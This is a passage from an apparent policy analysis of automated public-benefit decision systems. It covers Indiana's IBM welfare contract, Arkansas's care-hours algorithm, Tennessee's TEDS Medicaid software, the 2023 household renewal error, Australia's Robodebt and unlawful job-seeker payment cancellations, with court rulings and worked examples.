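The refusal notice made the mistake hard to fix. The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief* reports that the notice gave "failure to cooperate" as the reason without naming the missing document. The applicant could guess which document it was, or send all 25 again and run the same 22 percent risk of a mistake.

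Sheila Perdue, the lead plaintiff, thought she had done her best to give the agency everything it wanted. Months later, the agency told her that her benefits would end because she had failed to cooperate. The ACLU of Indiana says tens of thousands of people with severe disabilities received the same explanation. That figure comes from one side of the lawsuit and includes refusals whether or not they were wrong.

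IBM's contract included penalties for inaccurate decisions, stricter than the error measures then in use. But they would apply only once the new system was running in every county, which never happened. IBM did pay damages for missing some of its deadlines. If those deadlines counted a refusal as a finished case, refusing an incomplete file would have helped IBM meet them.

The trial court found that the agency's procedures as a whole protected people enough, but the Indiana Court of Appeals disagreed in 2010. Two years later the state's Supreme Court also held that the notices explained too little, according to Case Clips' *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012). But it allowed the agency to deny food stamps to someone who failed to cooperate. The trial court would have allowed this only if the applicant *refused* to cooperate, which someone who can't find an old utility bill hasn't done. Indiana could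 therefore keep its rule if it explained its denials properly. By then the state had modified the system, but an ACLU lawyer told the Indianapolis Business Journal that the problem persisted.

### IBM's defence

IBM could point to events that neither side had planned for. After the pilot began, Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled, and applications for benefits rose sharply. The parties suspended the rollout because of floods in 2008. The state also expanded IBM's work eleven times, once to add a health insurance programme that drew far more applications than the state had projected.

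In an annual survey in October 2008, the head of the responsible division gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten. That December, Daniels said the new system was "far better than what preceded it". The state ended the contract less than a year later, after federal Medicaid officials had complained that people were being wrongly disenrolled and that refusals didn't properly explain the right to appeal.

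Indiana and IBM sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled for IBM, though he told both parties that neither deserved to win. He awarded IBM $12 million, bringing the total the state owed it to $52 million, according to Law360 (2012). Higher courts then ruled that IBM had materially breached the contract. Justice David noted that IBM had neither requested changes because of a worsening economy, as the contract allowed, nor given notice of a natural disaster, as it required. IBM executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009.

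When the case returned to the trial court, the judge awarded Indiana $128 million and credited IBM with about $49.5 million in fees (Indiana Supreme Court, 2019). The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the damages, with one justice dissenting in part, but changed the date from which interest ran (Case Clips, 2019).

The recession is still a plausible explanation for some of the delays, because the old county offices would have faced the same surge. It doesn't explain why the agency sent people notices without identifying the missing document.

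### Arkansas sorts people into tiers

For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas decided how much help with daily tasks at home to give disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. They commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week, according to the case summary on Midpage. In 2016 the state merged two programmes into one, ARChoices, and gave the decision to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. About 8,000 people were in the programme, the Associated Press (2018) reports.

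Arkansas kept its standard assessment, but the algorithm now used the answers to place each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal Medicaid agency had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool". One argument for such a tool is that two nurses may award different hours to people with the same needs.

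A hypothetical example shows what the state gave up in return. Suppose the assessor asks whether a man needs help eating, washing, using the toilet and getting out of bed, and the program gives one point for each yes.

| Points | Weekly hours |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 15 |
| 2–3 | 30 |
| 4 | 45 |

A man who needs help with all four tasks gets 45 hours a week. At his next assessment he says he can feed himself on good days, and the assessor records that he can eat alone. His score drops to three points and he loses 15 hours. A nurse with discretion could have cut one or two hours, or none if he lived alone and had more bad days than good.

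A programming fault would be harder to find. If the program failed to read the answer about getting out of bed, everyone who needed help with all four tasks would score three points and get 30 hours. The assessor could check every answer on the form without finding a mistake, because the fault would be in how the program converts the answers into a tier.

The people who sued alleged that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut that size would take someone who had been getting 56 hours a week from eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. People with large cuts had the most reason to sue, so the average cut for all 8,000 was probably smaller.

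### The same algorithm, properly announced

Seven people brought the Arkansas suit in January 2017 to challenge how the state had adopted the algorithm. They argued that the state's public notice of the new rules had not mentioned it. People could not object to the algorithm without knowing that the state planned to use it. A court temporarily barred the state from applying the new rules to the plaintiffs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the state from using the algorithm until it had lawfully adopted a rule.

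The state could not simply give the decision back to its nurses. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that a federal official wrote that her agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Within days Arkansas tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule. The department said an ordinary rule would take months and it wouldn't make thousands of people wait for services. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, replied in the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) that "there is no emergency except that DHS wants there to be one". Others pointed out that the department had known about the lawsuit for more than a year.

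Griffen blocked the emergency rule too, a week after his first order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). He also held the department in contempt, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed that finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of his order (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019)).

The department then took the algorithm through the ordinary procedure. Disabled people testified that it had left them with too few hours, and two legislative committees recommended against it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care* reports that a subcommittee still cleared the rules, though its chairman, Kim Hammer, said this was not the system legislators wanted. One legislator, Miller, told the newspaper that the algorithm had cut his own care. The department said it was considering a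 more flexible system for the following year.

The plaintiffs had won the right to notice and a chance to comment, which the state could provide without changing any tier. A lawsuit about rulemaking can temporarily stop an algorithm without requiring the judge to decide whether it gives people the right number of hours.

### Tennessee's missing records

Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, launched new eligibility software called TEDS statewide in May 2019. Deloitte, which Michigan later hired to replace MiDAS, designed and built it. Unlike the two older systems, TEDS could decide cases without a person, and it often approved applications overnight. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals a month and rechecked another 200,000 cases because something had changed. *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a 116-page ruling by Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court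 for the Middle District of Tennessee, describes what went wrong.

Many of the faults concerned Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit whose recipients get TennCare automatically. Some people who lose SSI can keep TennCare under special rules. One rule applies to adults who became disabled before age 22 and lose SSI because they start receiving Social Security on a parent's record. TennCare ignores all of that income. Under another, the Pickle rule, TennCare ignores only the cost-of-living increases since the person lost SSI.

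Suppose the monthly income limit is $800 and a disabled man receives $1,000 in Social Security on his late father's record, including $100 of such increases. He qualifies under the first rule, which counts none of that income, but not under the Pickle rule, which excludes only the $100 and leaves him with $900. When TennCare moved Michael Hill's data into TEDS in January 2019, the software wrongly put him in the Pickle category, correctly found that his income was too high for it, and failed to identify that he qualified under the other rule. His lawyers explained the error to the state in June 2019, but it did not restore him to the right category until April 2020.

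The court found several other faults:

| Fault | Consequence |
|---|---|
| TEDS did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for widows and widowers until April 2023 | It could miss people in both categories |
| TEDS failed to recognise some people's current SSI payments | They lost cover to which SSI entitled them |
| The transfer of records merged unrelated families or dropped people from their households | Letters went to the wrong address |
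| TEDS copied a newborn's home address but not his separate mailing address | His approval notice went to the wrong place |
| An old system supplied federal data only once a month | One man's income appeared too high |

TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family because they shared an old case number. This error came from moving old records and was separate from the 2023 household error in automatic renewals. TennCare sent its requests for information to the wrong address, got no reply and ended coverage for Davis and her five children. Davis then couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way of knowing which other households it had mixed up, so it relied on people to appeal or reapply, but someone in Davis's position would not get the letter telling her to do so.

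### Appeals that asked people to find the fault

Every notice that ended someone's coverage included the sentence "Before we made our decision we looked at you for different kinds of coverage." Crenshaw found this misleading because TEDS could not reliably check whether people qualified for some categories. Hill's sister read the sentence and believed TennCare had considered the category he belonged in.

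Under another policy, TennCare closed an appeal unless the patient raised what it considered a valid dispute about the facts. Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, was receiving SSI when an error in a data feed caused TEDS to find her ineligible under every category. The questionnaire she had to complete didn't ask about SSI. TennCare closed her first appeal because she had not identified the error, though she had little way of knowing about the data feed. She went two months without cover and avoided treatment.

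Johnny Walker lost his TennCare cover in July 2019, appealed too late and reapplied, but TennCare refused him again. In October the Tennessee Justice Center, a legal group, wrote to TennCare's chief lawyer to say that Walker had received SSI since he was 17. TennCare found its error the next day. Because of these cases, TennCare began in 2020 to check with the Social Security Administration that a person's SSI had really stopped before refusing cover on that basis.

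TennCare argued that TEDS did consider every category because its rules tested people for each one in turn. It attributed wrong results to inaccurate data, staff mistakes or other defects, and said it had enrollees in every category. This may describe the program accurately, but a test run without the necessary record gives the same result as no test. Crenshaw held that TennCare was responsible for errors by both its software and its staff.

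Crenshaw ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. But he excluded the plaintiffs' expert, whose method he considered unreliable, and found too little evidence that TennCare's in-person help for disabled people was inadequate. He also acknowledged that TEDS worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says the court ordered the two sides to try mediation, with a hearing on remedies if that failed and possible appeals afterwards.

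### Who pays to change a rule

A faulty rule may stay in place after the state has recognised the fault, because repairs compete for time and money. TennCare's notices used to cite a 95-page collection of regulations instead of the rule that applied to the patient. Kimberly Hagan, the official with the final say over TEDS, admitted that federal law required a specific citation. The state was still rewriting its rules when TEDS launched. It finished them in August 2019 but kept the general citation until December 2022, and more than 179,000 people received notices containing it. Hagan testified that the state had to focus first on other changes it considered critical. TennCare also waited until September 2023 to add questions about past SSI to its forms, although a few questions could have made up for some of the missing data.

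Changes to Indiana's system went through formal change orders, numbered up to at least 133. When the state decided in September 2009 to return eligibility decisions to local offices, it asked IBM to carry this out, but the two could not agree on a price. The next month, the state announced that it was ending the contract. By then the project had lasted 36 months and cost $437 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*. Indiana took over some of IBM's subcontracts, and the courts held that it owed the company $40 million for the right to do so, despite IBM's breach.

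Tennessee still pays Deloitte to maintain and update TEDS. An investigation by KFF Health News and Fortune found that around 25 states used similar Deloitte systems and that the company had made $6 billion from them, including about $823 million from Tennessee, according to WPLN's *A court ruling against TennCare drops*. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* puts the cost of building the Tennessee system at more than $400 million. The $823 million may include maintenance and other work.

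The WPLN journalist said all of these states had similar problems, but they may have had different faults. Tennessee merged families because of duplicate case numbers in its own old records, and a state with better records could have used the same software without this error. A mistake in a shared component could affect many states, but each might still have to order its own repair and decide how soon to make it.

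The contracts also give enrollees little power to hold the vendor accountable. IBM argued that the broad aims in its agreement, such as accurate and timely decisions, could not add to its specific obligations. Justice David agreed, but he counted IBM's efforts towards those aims as one measure of its performance. Indiana could sue IBM for falling short, but the damages went to the state, not to people like Perdue. In Tennessee the patients sued the head of TennCare, not Deloitte, so the ruling imposes no duty on the company or on the other states that use its systems.

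## Automatic Medicaid renewal and the household error of 2023

States normally check once a year whether each person on Medicaid still qualifies. Federal rules require them to look first at data they already hold, and to renew coverage without asking for a form if those data are enough. This is called ex parte renewal, and it differs from most of the automation described so far because the automatic decision continues a benefit. In 2023, about 30 states turned out to be checking the eligibility of whole households instead of individuals. According to GAO (2024), about 420,000 eligible people, including children, temporarily lost their coverage as a result.

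### From a database to a renewal

Each month the state identifies the people whose renewals are due, and its system looks for evidence that they still qualify. *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* (Corallo and Tolbert, 2023) lists some of the sources a state can use, including its own wage records, federal tax data and food-assistance files. If the data show that someone still qualifies, the state renews their coverage and sends them a notice listing the information it used. They have to respond only if something in the notice is wrong, according to CMS (2022), which oversees the states' Medicaid programmes.

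If the data are missing, or suggest that she earns too much, the state sends her a renewal form. People who qualify mainly on income get a form with the known details filled in, and they have at least 30 days to return it. Anyone who doesn't return the form loses coverage, even though the state has not found her ineligible. Officials call this a procedural disenrollment. If she sends the form within 90 days of losing coverage, the state must reconsider her case without a new application.

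A computer can therefore approve a renewal by itself, but a record of high income only prompts a form asking the person for more information. This is risky because many people don't answer. *Unveiling the Human Experience of Medicaid Renewals* (Kropp, Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the form can run to more than a dozen pages. It may also go to an old address.

CMS wrote the current approach into its rules after the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Tsai (2024), who ran the agency's Medicaid centre, explains in *State Compliance with Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements by December 31, 2026* that the rules were meant to reduce paperwork and keep eligible people from dropping in and out of coverage. GAO cites federal research linking gaps in coverage to worse health and higher programme costs.

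### One family, two results

CMS sent states an example of a mother, Maria, and her four-year-old son, John, whose household income is twice the federal poverty level. Their state's Medicaid income limit is 133 percent of that level for adults and 210 percent for children. If the poverty level for two people were $20,000, the family's income would be $40,000, above Maria's limit of $26,600 but below John's limit of $42,000.

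The state should renew John's coverage at once and send a form about Maria. Under the faulty logic, Maria's result stopped the renewal for both of them.

| | Individual logic | Household logic |
|---|---|---|
| After the data check | John renewed, form sent for Maria | Form sent for both |
| Maria returns the form and confirms the income | John stays, Maria loses Medicaid | John stays, Maria loses Medicaid |
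| Maria does not return the form | John stays, Maria loses Medicaid | Both lose Medicaid |

The two methods give the same final result if Maria replies, so someone who tested the software only with completed forms could have missed the fault. Maria has little reason to reply if she knows she earns too much to qualify, and she may not realise that her son's coverage depends on her reply.

Adults could lose coverage in the same way. In another of CMS's examples, a couple and their daughter have an income at 90 percent of the poverty level, below the limit for each of them, but the state can't verify some other requirement for the father. If he doesn't return the form, a system that renews by household ends coverage for his wife and daughter too.

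The same mistake could arise in several ways. *Individual/household determinations*, a guide from the US Digital Service (a federal technology team), describes systems that stopped a whole case because of a flag on one person, applied the adult income limit to children, or excluded families whose members qualified under different kinds of rules. Some systems filtered out entire households before testing anyone's eligibility.

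Household logic also reduces the number of automatic renewals. Suppose each member of a family of four has an 80 percent chance of passing the data check. Individual logic would automatically renew 80 percent of such people. Household logic would renew them only if all four passed, which would happen about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴) if the chances were independent. The real difference would be smaller, because members of a family usually share an income and tend to pass or fail together.

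States had a sensible reason for treating families as a unit. Writing for the National Association of Medicaid Directors, McEvoy says in *NAMD responds to ex parte issue* that enrollees had asked for fewer applications when several people in a household had Medicaid. CMS lets a state process a family together and send it a single decision notice. The mistake was making one person's renewal depend on another's paperwork.

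### How a federal team found it

USDS came across this error while trying to help states with low automatic renewal rates after a three-year pandemic ban on removing people from Medicaid ended in March 2023. USDS's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers* reports that some states completed more than half of their renewals automatically, and others less than a tenth.

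Luke Farrell, a product lead on the project, describes the method in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. The team reviewed each state's renewal rules as the programmers had written them, and used data to see where enrollees dropped out of the automatic process. It put policy directors and programmers in the same meetings to compare what the rules required with what the software did. One mistake Farrell mentions was multiplying quarterly income by 12 to get annual income, so someone who earned $6,000 a quarter would appear to earn $72,000 a year instead of $24,000. Another was denying children because their parents were ineligible.

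USDS says it was the first to identify the household fault, which it saw in several states' systems. CMS raised the problem with states in mid-August, by McEvoy's account, and wrote to all of them on 30 August. The letter, *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), told them to test their software and report back by 13 September. It also covered the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which insures many children whose families earn too much for Medicaid.

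On 21 September CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that nearly 500,000 people would regain their coverage. The problem affected 29 states and Washington, D.C., according to Lieb (2023), in *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*. The numbers varied widely:

| State | Early estimate of people affected |
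|---|---|
| Nevada | More than 100,000 |
| Pennsylvania | More than 100,000 |
| New York | About 70,000, including 41,000 children |
| West Virginia | Fewer than 5,500 children |
| Massachusetts | About 4,800, none of them children |
| Nebraska | No more than a couple of thousand |

Some of this spread reflects the size of the states' programmes and how soon they resumed removals. But Nevada's estimate was higher than New York's even though Nevada has far fewer people, so how its software worked or how people responded to its forms probably mattered too.

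The early estimates were also rough. GAO's later total was about 420,000, and it found that only two states had reinstated more than 50,000 people each, so at least one of Nevada, Pennsylvania and New York must have reinstated fewer people than it first reported. Some families may have regained coverage on their own in the meantime. But CMS told states that couldn't quickly identify the affected individuals to reinstate the whole household, so the later total may include some adults who no longer qualified.

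Several state directors said they had not known they were breaking a rule. "It was never clear that this was against the rule or against the regulation," said Cindy Beane of West Virginia. She said her state would otherwise have changed its practice long before. Mike Levine of Massachusetts said he wished he had heard about it a year earlier.

The regulation's wording supports CMS, since a state must decide without requiring information from "the individual" where it can. But CMS had chances to notice the problem. McEvoy says the agency had certified some of the systems without specifically mentioning this requirement, and had not raised it when reviewing states' plans for resuming renewals. An official who read only the written policy might have seen that a state renewed coverage automatically and assumed it did so correctly.

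### Nine years, or five months

The renewal rules took effect in 2014, according to *Unwinding Watch*, a tracker from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank. State systems could therefore have been wrongly reviewing households instead of individuals for more than nine years by the time CMS wrote its letter. It is less certain how long each state had done this. Illinois told GAO that it had programmed its system to review households because it did not think federal guidance required a review of each person. Beane's remark suggests that West Virginia's practice was old too, but other states may have introduced the error later.

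The pandemic would have hidden the error's effects for three of those years. Starting in 2020, Congress gave states extra Medicaid money if they kept people enrolled. Some states stopped renewals altogether, so their systems went unused. Another 22 kept reviewing eligibility but did not remove anyone. If Maria had ignored a form in 2021, John would have kept Medicaid, so nobody would have complained.

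That doesn't explain why the fault escaped notice before 2020. One likely reason is that a state would have attributed John's removal to an unreturned form, which looks like a family's mistake rather than a programmer's. His mother could have reapplied, and he might have regained coverage without anyone asking why he had lost it. CMS also had less information before April 2023, when states had to start sending it monthly figures on renewals and removals. Corallo and Tolbert credit this reporting with drawing attention to the automatic process.

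The pause also meant that the fault could affect more people at once. Medicaid enrolment grew from 63.8 million in February 2020 to 86.2 million three years later, and states then had 12 to 14 months to resume regular renewals. By late September 2023 they had removed more than 7 million people, so the 500,000 in CMS's first estimate made up about 7 percent of removals. GAO later put total removals after the restart at 27 million, and 420,000 is about 1.6 percent of that total. If the fault had continued to cause 7 percent of removals, it would have affected nearly 1.9 million people.

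States resumed removing people from Medicaid in April 2023, and CMS identified the household error about four and a half months later. That was fast compared with Michigan's false fraud findings, but it took about nine years if the count starts in 2014 rather than after the pandemic pause. The number of children who wrongly lost coverage before the pandemic is unknown.

### Repair by hand

CMS ordered affected states to stop the wrongful removals at once, restore coverage without a gap and correct their systems. It could withhold part of their extra pandemic funding if they refused. Restored coverage could pay a family's medical bills from the months without Medicaid, but it couldn't make up for appointments or prescriptions they had skipped during that time.

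Reprogramming would take months in some states, so CMS offered them temporary alternatives:

- Staff could check every household that had not returned its form and renew the members who still qualified.
- The state could suspend renewals for households with more than one member.
- It could extend an affected person's coverage for up to 12 months without a new review.
- It could propose another method for CMS to approve.

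New York chose manual review until its contractors could deliver a permanent fix, which it expected early in 2024. It restored coverage for 12 months to the people it had wrongly removed. Maryland halted procedural disenrollments in August 2023 and reinstated 5,153 people under 19, according to Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of ‘inappropriate’ Medicaid terminations*. The halt kept another 19,938 people covered that month, though some may have been ineligible.

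USDS suggested a workaround that would let states keep running the faulty software while programmers worked on a replacement. Before the monthly renewal run, a state would copy its live data into a separate test system and run the renewals there. Staff would then search the results for people who had wrongly lost coverage and renew them in the live system before the real run began. This depends on writing a search that identifies the right people, which is easier than rebuilding the eligibility system but can also contain mistakes.

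CMS officials told GAO that every affected person had regained coverage by January 2024. Some states were still doing the individual renewals by hand in April.

Stopping removals also costs money. GAO reports that a separate defect in California delayed the removal of about 175,000 people who no longer qualified. The state and federal governments paid for coverage they should have ended, and those people had no reason to complain. Suspending renewals for every large household can have the same effect on a smaller scale, and CMS accepted that risk to protect eligible people.

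Tsai reports that CMS found at least one breach of the renewal rules in nearly every state during this period. The agency gave all states until 31 December 2026 to comply with all existing renewal requirements and required states with unresolved problems to report every six months.

### What the renewal rates show

Kropp and colleagues report that the average share of renewals that states completed automatically rose from 25 percent in April 2023 to 46 percent in January 2024. Rates varied widely between states. According to Farrell, Oregon renewed 86 percent of people automatically in July 2023, while Pennsylvania renewed less than 5 percent. States have changed their systems since then, so these figures may not reflect their present rates.

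Corallo and Tolbert use a different measure, the share of *successful* renewals that were automatic. By 2 October 2023 that share was 55 percent nationally, ranging from 3 percent in Wyoming to 99 percent in North Carolina. Like Upstart's automation rate, this measure leaves out people who were refused or gave up, so it can rise simply because fewer people return their forms.

Farrell and his co-authors estimated the effect of the federal help in California, New York, South Carolina and Wisconsin. Compared with other states, the share of automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and the share of people who kept coverage by any route rose by 7.7. Roughly two thirds of the additional automatic renewals therefore seem to have saved work by replacing renewals that would have happened on paper, while the rest seem to have also kept people insured who would otherwise have lost coverage.

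These estimates come from a group that includes the project's former product lead. USDS also chose states partly for their need and their willingness to take part, so those states might have improved faster than others anyway. But the timing supports the claim that the software changes mattered. Hawaii removed an unnecessary barrier in two weeks, and a state official said the state's automatic renewal rate was up 15 percent the following month.

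### Checking work as well as income

Beginning in 2027, states must verify that certain Medicaid enrollees are working, studying or doing community service (Menchaca and Mansell, 2025, *Don't let work requirements become the next expensive government tech meltdown*). Farrell recommends building on ex parte renewal by connecting more data sources and asking enrollees for proof only when those sources don't supply it.

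The new question is harder to answer than the old one. Suppose a state needs evidence that a woman worked in March, and its wage records show that she earned $3,900 from January through March. She may have earned $1,300 each month, or lost her job at the end of February. Spreading the total evenly would repeat the assumption behind many of Michigan's false fraud findings, and here it would wrongly pass her if she had lost her job. A food-bank volunteer wouldn't appear in the wage records. If the state finds no record and sends a form, the outcome again depends on whether the person returns it.

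Georgia already has a work requirement, and Farrell says the state has spent twice as much on administration and consultants as on health care under the programme. This suggests that states can't count on the checks being cheap, though setup costs or low enrolment can also raise the ratio, and it doesn't measure how accurately Georgia checks work. Farrell, a critic of the policy, expects around 5 million people to lose their insurance under the national requirements, mostly because of paperwork. The result will depend partly on how many people states can clear automatically.

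States will have less help this time. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) replaced USDS, and Farrell and many of his colleagues resigned. He says CMS has much less capacity to assist states. Menchaca and Mansell warned in September 2025 that without clear federal guidance the work requirements could cause the largest multi-state technology failure since the pandemic. The new checks also begin just after the deadline for correcting the old renewal faults, so a state that misses the deadline may have to add the checks to a system it is still repairing.

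## Australia: Robodebt and the unlawful payment cancellations of 2022 to 2024

Like Michigan, which wrongly accused people of fraud by averaging their wages over a quarter, Australia used averaged income in a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and averaged income over a whole year. Less than three years after it ended, another Australian system began unlawfully cancelling job seekers' benefits because its software had not been updated after Parliament changed the law.

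### A year's income in equal parts

Australia pays unemployment benefits fortnightly and reduces each payment according to what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax records usually gave only a total for the year or for the length of a job. Robodebt compared those totals with the income people had reported, and if they differed, it could spread the total evenly across the fortnights it covered.

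Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging his A$26,000 over the whole year assigns him A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, say the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, the first A$100 of earnings doesn't count, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 60 cents.

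reduction = 0.60 × (1,000 − 100) = A$540 a fortnight

debt = 13 × 540 = A$7,020

He owes nothing, but the scheme bills him for almost everything he received. Averaging is reliable only when income hardly changes, and people who claim unemployment benefits for part of a year have usually just lost or found a job.

Before Robodebt, staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefit offices, treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They asked the person to explain it and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. This took time, so they pursued only a small share of the mismatches. They sometimes resorted to averaging, but they did not usually establish debts that way.

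Under Robodebt the department sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the income online. Anyone who disagreed had to find old payslips or bank statements, sometimes from an employer that no longer existed. If the person didn't reply, or couldn't supply enough detail, the department used the average. It could add a 10 percent penalty and take the money from a tax refund. The law required the government to establish that someone had been overpaid before it could claim a debt, but in practice the recipient had to prove that there had been no overpayment.

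Some people who received these letters really had under-reported their income but, as in Michigan, an average could not show which ones.

### The warnings and the court cases

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year nevertheless said no new legislation was needed. A royal commission later found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. He rejected the finding.

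In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, correctly ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher body, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who brought the case. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it in draft.

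Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The government recalculated it as zero, which left her little to sue over. It also dropped the debt of the next claimant, Deanna Amato, but her case continued. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later, and on 27 November it consented to a court declaration that Amato's debt was invalid.

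A class action followed. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved its settlement in June 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government gave up the claims, returned the money and paid A$112 million more, including legal costs.

The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported on 7 July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and made 57 recommendations. Evidence it gathered about what officials had known gave the class members grounds to reopen their settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them another A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

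*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) quotes a passage from the commission's report in which the commission named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm. A clerk who averaged the same income by hand would have produced the same unlawful debt, but automation let the department make the mistake hundreds of thousands of times and removed the phone call to an employer that might have exposed it.

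### From "must" to "may"

The second case concerns the Targeted Compliance Framework, which Australia introduced in 2018. Job seekers on benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Someone who misses one without a valid reason gets a demerit. After five demerits, Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services, assesses whether she is capable of meeting her requirements. If it decides she is, she enters the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs her one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and she has to wait four weeks and apply again.

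Before a cancellation, an official at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none, they recorded the failure, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. Until 2022, this fitted the law, which said that the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty in such a case.

An amendment that took effect on 8 April 2022 replaced "must" with "may". The official now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response in the person's circumstances. Suppose a man forgets a morning appointment and turns up that afternoon. He has no excuse for missing it, but the official could decide four weeks without income is too harsh. The government's explanatory memorandum gave a similar example.

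Officials did not consider the second question, and the software did not check it. Once an official recorded the failure, the software cancelled the payment, as before. According to *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, a page by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), this happened 985 times to 964 people before the department paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. An official had looked at every case, so these decisions were not touchless. The software automated only the last step, which was the one the law had changed.

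### Two teams and a missed question

DEWR told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that it had planned no changes to its processes because it had meant the amendment to reflect existing practice. Its policy team assumed the lawyers knew that the computer cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood what the new wording required. The lawyers said the amendment was "never designed to support automation of decisions".

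Services Australia nearly caught the problem in April 2021, a month before the bill went to Parliament, when it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". The two agencies met on 27 April. DEWR repeated in an email that the bill would support existing processes and not change them, and the Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

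DEWR's reading had some basis, because one purpose of the amendment was to support the existing practice of quickly restoring a payment when officials accepted an excuse after the cancellation. But the memorandum also stated that officials could decline to cancel a payment whenever doing so was "not the appropriate response". Parliament had given job seekers something like the hardship clause that Bovens and Zouridis proposed for Dutch speeding fines.

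### Can software exercise a discretion?

Australian law allows the Secretary, the department's head, to arrange for a computer to make social security decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. A program can easily apply a provision that uses the word "must", because it only has to check whether the conditions are met. When a provision uses "may", someone has to decide what matters in the particular case, and the 2022 amendment did not list the factors to consider.

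A programmer could write such a list. Suppose the system exempts anyone with a record of homelessness, serious illness or domestic violence. A woman with none of these carelessly misses her third appointment, but she is due to start a job next week and needs her benefit to pay for the train. The program would cancel her payment, although an official could see that this might make her lose the job. The programmer could add a rule for people about to start work, but the next unusual case would need another rule.

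The Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions says the courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. It recommends that agencies get independent legal advice before automating a discretion. A safer design would have the computer exempt people on the list from cancellation and send all other cases to an official. A gap in the list would then create more work for staff, but it would not cause anyone to lose a payment.

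Deciding cases from a written list would be more consistent than leaving them to officials, which was also an argument for Arkansas's algorithm. But consistency could not justify Australia's system, because it made no allowance for circumstances.

### Checks that shared the mistake

Services Australia checked the quality of its decisions to find any that the law did not support, but the checkers assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful and so had no reason to flag them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that a team that investigated serious harm to customers was also unlikely to find the problem, because the cancellations would not have looked like poor administration.

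DEWR tested its software against business rules, the written instructions programmers follow when building the system. Nobody had updated those rules to reflect the amendment, so a program that always cancelled passed the tests. Testers could find the error only by checking the software against the Act itself, and the Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR's tests did this.

DEWR found some ordinary programming faults but was slow to correct them. In April 2020 its IT staff discovered that the system kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and in June 2021 they found a second fault with the same effect. DEWR released the fixes in August and September 2023. Together the two faults affected 1,165 people. The fixes caused a third fault, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before DEWR corrected it in April 2024.

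### Ten months of advice

Outside lawyers noticed the unlawful cancellations in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else, two months after the royal commission had reported on Robodebt. The error had by then run for about 17 months. DEWR needed almost another ten to stop it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem |
| About six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
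| March 2024 | DEWR receives a draft |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses the cancellations |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finish the advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman |
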